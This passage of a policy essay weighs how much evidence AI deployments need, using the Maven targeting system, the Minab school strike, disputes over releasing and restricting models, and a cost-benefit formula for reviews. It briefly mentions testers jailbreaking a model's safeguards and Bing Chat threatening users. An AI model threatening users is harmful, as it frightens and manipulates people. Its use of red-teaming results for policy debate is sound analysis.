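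Both descriptions are accurate, but only the first determines whether Eddy's rule applies. Eddy classed decisions by how many other decisions they settle, not by how much anyone knows. A health ministry that writes the first guideline for a new disease is still writing a policy, even though it has hardly any evidence. The lack of evidence makes a written rationale more useful, since later readers need to know which parts were guesses. The single-case argument does show that a developer cannot have the kind of evidence that a committee on blood pressure has. The developer's rationale must rest on tests, reasoning and comparisons with other models.

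A model also stops being a single case once people use it. Millions of conversations in the first few days give a company plenty of data about common harms such as flattery, if it looks for them, but almost none about a disaster that one user in a hundred million might cause.

The number of customers is a poor guide to whether a deployment is more like an individual decision or a policy. The Pentagon is a single customer, but *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, estimates that about 80,000 people use the military software in which Anthropic's model Claude ran until this autumn. A contract with such a customer settles in advance how tens of thousands of people may use the model. Exceptions can also accumulate. Project Glasswing roughly quadrupled in two months, and the FDA watches for that kind of growth in requests for unapproved drugs.

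### Claude in the Maven targeting system

Doctors have latitude with a single patient for four main reasons. The patient consents, the doctor knows things about the patient that no trial could show, most of the harm falls on the patient, and the doctor can stop the treatment. Military use of Claude is a hard test of all four, especially consent.

Palantir, an American data company, makes the Maven Smart System for the US military, which combines satellite images, drone video, radar signals and other intelligence on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. AI models mark possible targets, and an officer can choose one, compare the available weapons and order the strike from the same screen. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and CSIS reports that Claude then supplied Maven's language abilities, such as answering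 analysts' questions about the data.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the White House counted more than 13,000 in 38 days. On the first day, a missile hit a primary school in Minab. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, count at least 157 dead, including 120 children. Klare puts the total above 170. The New York Times, citing US officials, reported that an investigation had found the United States responsible.

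These facts come from several sources that broadly agree. The role of AI in the strike is in dispute:

- The Washington Post reported that Maven, with Claude inside it, had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. This does not show that it suggested the school.
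- A preliminary military assessment found that intelligence maps failed to show that the building, once part of a base, had become a school. By Klare's account, it had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials also told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.
- Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people who worked from outdated information, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing targets.
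- An unreleased Pentagon review reportedly blames old intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Maven, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026).

Some of these accounts are compatible, since an old map can put a school on a target list and a rushed process can leave nobody time to notice. But the public evidence does not establish that Claude contributed to the strike. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played. Whoever made the mistake, the strike shows who bears the risk when a military customer uses a model to help choose targets.

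### Testing the reasons for latitude

The Pentagon agreed to Anthropic's terms, but the people of Minab were not a party to them. No army asks civilians on the other side to consent to its weapons. The laws of war protect them in other ways, for instance by requiring commanders to check that a target is military. The case for the deployment therefore depends on evidence that those checks work, because there is no equivalent of a patient's signed consent. The same is true, less starkly, of Project Glasswing, whose partners could use a powerful hacking tool without asking the people whose data might be at risk if someone stole the tool.

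The second reason is local knowledge. An oncologist knows both her patient and a good deal about the drug. In Maven, by contrast, Anthropic knew the model but not how officers used it in a given strike, while the military knew its targets but had not built the model. Amodei argued that the use did not violate Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision, but Anthropic was badly placed to check how well that safeguard worked.

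Years before the strike, a military intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in Minab and recorded them. Semafor reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Investigators found that others missed the analyst's note and that the military's systems did not share data, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Local knowledge therefore justifies latitude only if it reaches the decision-maker in time. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many officers work in parallel, so each target may have had far more than 86 seconds of attention, but the pace explains why critics worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it.

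In some bespoke deployments, any harm falls only on the customer. If a bank uses a model to look for flaws in its own software and the model finds nothing useful, the bank has wasted its money. In Maven, almost all the serious harm falls on people other than the customer.

An AI deployment can look easier to reverse than a medical treatment. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in an evening, while many drugs take longer than that to leave the body. But a customer that has built a model into its own systems cannot drop it as easily, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how long that can take. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to allow "any lawful use" of Claude and kept its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and judges upheld that decision in September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals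 court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Officials planned to remove Claude by the end of August. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), citing the BBC, reports that they stopped using it only in October because so many systems contained it. Palantir's technology chief then said that the change had had no operational impact, according to *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026). Palantir has a commercial reason to say so, but on this account the military could reverse the deployment, though slowly, whereas it cannot reverse a strike.

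| Reason for latitude | Unapproved drug for one patient | Bank that scans its own code with a restricted model | Claude in Maven |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at risk consent | Yes | The bank does, but its customers do not | No |
| Decision-maker knows the case | The doctor examines the patient | The bank knows its own systems | The military missed what its own analyst knew |
| Harm stays with the user | Mostly | Mostly, unless someone steals access to the model | No |
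| Decision is easy to reverse | The doctor can stop the drug, though damage may last | Access can end at once, but a leak may be permanent | Removal took months, and the deaths are permanent |

The bank and the military are both bespoke customers, but the bank has a fair claim to latitude while the military has very little claim to it. A developer therefore cannot lower its standard of evidence just because it has chosen the recipient.

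Anthropic was not necessarily responsible for supplying all the missing evidence. An article in Lawfare argues that the armed forces, not private companies, should be expected to guard against inappropriate military use of AI. It describes a Pentagon programme, begun in 2022, to prevent mistaken attacks, and says the department has since scrapped such practices. If the Pentagon is responsible for preventing misuse, it is also responsible for showing that officers check targets properly. A developer can still ask to see that evidence before signing a contract.

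### Who has to supply the evidence

Eddy's rule requires the people who make a policy to justify it. When a company wants to release a model and a government wants to stop it, the rule does not settle which of them must justify its position first, and the answer can decide the outcome.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, British testers were still attacking its safeguards. If Anthropic had to justify the release, its evidence was incomplete and it should have waited. Three days later, officials had one jailbreak of doubtful value. If they had to justify a restriction, their evidence was thin and the model should have stayed available. The same rule therefore supports withholding Fable 5 on the Tuesday and keeping it available on the Friday, although the evidence about the model had barely changed.

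In medicine, laws and contracts usually set the starting point, which differs between closely related decisions. A company may not sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. But hospitals could offer bone marrow transplants without a randomised trial, while insurers cited the lack of trials as a reason not to pay.

AI has no settled starting point, so people argue about what it should be. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed any new kind of regulation until people understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt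 highly committal policies.

Casper and colleagues reply that such a standard can keep the evidence from ever appearing. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company never published a report on what went wrong, so researchers could not learn from the incident. Companies also find some harms easier to measure than others, and many tests of harmlessness track a model's general ability instead. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years.

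They also point out that five of the 17 researchers had business affiliations that the article did not disclose. Those affiliations are a good reason to read the article with care, but they don't show that its argument is wrong. Eddy himself thought that a rule that leaves people less freedom needs stronger evidence.

More usefully, they distinguish two kinds of regulation in their reply. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does in food law. Process rules govern how developers do it, for example by requiring them to register their models, assess risks or report incidents. The equivalent in food law is a required nutrition label. Weak evidence may be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce evidence.

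The distinction is hard to maintain when a model is released. A requirement to have the model tested is a process rule, but if the developer must also wait for the result, it acts as a temporary ban. For example, when officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the public waited 13 days for it.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested after the veto, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) ease the problem by accepting comparisons with other industries, modelling, simulations and deliberate attacks on a system as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened. They note that people can predict the enormous damage a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. Medicine can give priority to randomised trials because its science is more mature. Under the report's broader standard of evidence, officials could justify restricting a model before it had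 hurt anyone.

Eddy built a mathematical model of cancer screening in the 1970s, so he could hardly object to modelling. But he wanted to stop policymakers from relying on the beliefs of experts, and a broad definition of evidence could let those beliefs count again if they are called analysis. An eminent researcher's confident forecast does not meet his concern, but a simulation does if its designers publish the assumptions and other people can change them to see what happens.

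Some developers and analysts have the opposite worry, that a government will demand proof of safety that nobody can give. Anthropic made a similar complaint about the recall of Fable 5, and the arithmetic supports it. A developer would need about three million realistic tests without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one task in a million.

This is a sound objection to a demand for proof, but Eddy asked only that the evidence match the claim. A developer who cannot show that a model is safe for everyone may be able to show that it is safe enough for certain users, with certain safeguards, for six months.

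Neither starting point is right for every case. If officials must always prove danger first, dangerous models will reach the public while they look for proof, and the developer, who has the model and the test results, has little reason to help. The public will go without useful models because of risks that were never real if developers must always prove safety first. A better approach is to compare the harm from releasing a dangerous model with the benefit lost by withholding a safe one, which requires evidence about both.

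### The missing evidence of benefit

Eddy's criteria required a treatment to improve net health outcomes, so a harmless treatment with no benefit would have failed. AI companies publish a lot about what their models can do and what might go wrong, but they seldom measure whether people are better off. A high score on a coding test is a surrogate outcome, like a shrinking tumour in medicine. Anthropic came closer to measuring benefit when it reported how many of the flaws found in its scan of open-source software had been repaired, since repairs make people safer.

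Maven's supporters mostly cite its speed. CSIS reports a tenfold increase in the number of targets the military could strike in a day, and exercises in which about 20 people matched the work of an Iraq war targeting team of more than 2,000. It also says Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". But the figures it gives as support cover output and staffing, not how often officers chose the wrong target.

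Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. This shows that the number of targets struck is a poor measure of success, but not that Maven failed, since the war might have gone no better without it.

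Evidence about harm to civilians is also discouraging. In *Maven's dawn*, a study for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined the first American use of AI targeting in Somalia. He found that civilian harm rose when the technology arrived, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. Other changes in the campaign could explain the rise, but so far this case does not support the claim that AI makes strikes more precise.

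Judging a restriction also requires evidence of a model's benefits. Without it, officials who delay the model may assume the delay does no harm, and a company that objects can cite only its sales.

### GRADE's individual and population perspectives

Medicine has since developed a more exact way to handle the difference between one patient and many. GRADE, which an international group of researchers began developing in 2000, helps panels turn medical evidence into recommendations. A panel rates its certainty about the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, and then makes a strong or weak recommendation.

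*The GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) framework* lists the questions a panel should answer first, including how large the desirable and undesirable effects are and how certain the evidence is. It has separate versions for clinical recommendations from an individual perspective, clinical recommendations from a population perspective, insurance coverage, and public health. *Evidence-to-decision frameworks*, a review of such methods for environmental health, finds that GRADE's versions cover the same 12 concepts. Cost, fairness, acceptability and feasibility matter more in public health decisions than in recommendations for individual patients.

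Antibiotics illustrate the difference. A panel that considers only the patient may find them worthwhile for a mild infection if they shorten the illness by a day and rarely cause side effects. A panel that takes the population perspective must also count the harm to people later infected by bacteria that have become resistant. The two panels can therefore reach different conclusions from the same trials.

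The distinction between individual and population perspectives suits AI better than the contrast between a committee and a doctor, because it separates who makes the decision from who is affected by it. A bank that wants a restricted model can take the individual perspective and ask whether the flaws it expects to find are worth the cost. The developer has to take the population perspective and also count the people an attacker could harm if the bank let the model leak, the smaller rivals that go without it, and everyone who would benefit from safer software. In the Maven case, someone taking the individual perspective would leave out the school and count only the Pentagon's gains and losses.

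Under GRADE, a panel that writes for individuals must still rate the certainty of its evidence honestly, and if the evidence is poor, it makes a weaker recommendation. A developer with poor evidence could similarly give a customer access for three months instead of three years.

### What a review is worth: a worked example

The size of a deployment does affect how much review is worth paying for. A simple formula shows how:

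Net value of a review = qL − C − Db

Here L is the loss that a bad deployment would cause, and q is the chance that the review prevents it. C is the cost of the review, D is the number of days it delays the deployment, and b is the benefit that users lose each day. If the result is positive, the review is worth more than it costs.

All the figures below are invented. A company plans to release a model to the public. A full review would cost $5 million, take 14 days and have a 2 per cent chance of averting a $5 billion loss. Each day of review would deprive the public of $3 million in benefits. The company could instead release the model to just 20 customers. They would forgo a total of $50,000 a day during a review, and could cause a loss of at most $200 million. For that release, the company could choose a smaller review that would cost $0.5 million and also take 14 days, but would be half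 as likely to avert the loss.

| Deployment and review | Expected loss averted (qL) | Cost of review (C) | Benefits forgone (Db) | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release, full review | $100 million | $5 million | $42 million | +$53 million |
| 20 customers, full review | $4 million | $5 million | $0.7 million | −$1.7 million |
| 20 customers, smaller review | $2 million | $0.5 million | $0.7 million | +$0.8 million |
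| 20 customers, full review, if one leak could cost $5 billion | $100 million | $5 million | $0.7 million | +$94.3 million |

The first three rows support something like medicine's distinction. A full review is worthwhile for the public release but wasteful for 20 customers, who should get a smaller review. The last row reverses this if one of the 20 could let the model leak, with consequences as bad as those of a flawed public release. A full review is then worth more for the 20 than for the public, because the danger is just as large and far fewer people have to wait.

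The review in the last row, though, would have to examine how the customers and the developer's own contractors protect their access, because more tests of the model would do little to prevent a leak. Protection of access is reportedly where Anthropic's security failed with Mythos Preview.

The formula also helps to assess proposals for better reviews. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, under the White House's executive order, the NSA both sets the standard for powerful models and decides which models meet it. It proposes that government-funded research centres check the NSA's work, and that officials publish their criteria for choosing trusted partners. The check would take time and money, but the paper considers the cost manageable because the centres already have secure buildings, expert staff and defence contracts. In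 the formula, the check would raise C, and perhaps D, in the hope of raising q. For the public release above, each extra percentage point of q is worth $50 million, which would pay for more than two weeks of further delay.

The least reliable number is q. The public review breaks even when q is 0.94 per cent, and nobody can measure a chance that small for a model that has never been released. Casper and colleagues quote the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate them. The same objection applies to q. But on these figures, a company that skips the review is still acting as if q were below 0.94 per cent, and it should be willing to state that assumption in writing.

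The formula leaves out several other things. Reviewers can also block a model that would have done no harm. What they learn from one model may help them review the next, and a developer who expects a review may prepare more carefully. If a rival already offers a similar model, users lose less by waiting, but the review also prevents less harm, since attackers can use the rival's model. The formula also doesn't count harm that a model does before its release, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

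Multiplying q by L also gives a 2 per cent chance of losing $5 billion the same weight as a certain loss of $100 million. Many people would pay extra to avoid the larger loss, especially if nobody could undo it.

Finally, the formula adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. If the public release had 100 million users, a 14-day delay would cost them an average of 42 cents each. The loss the delay might prevent could fall on the patients of a few hospitals, who may never have used the model.
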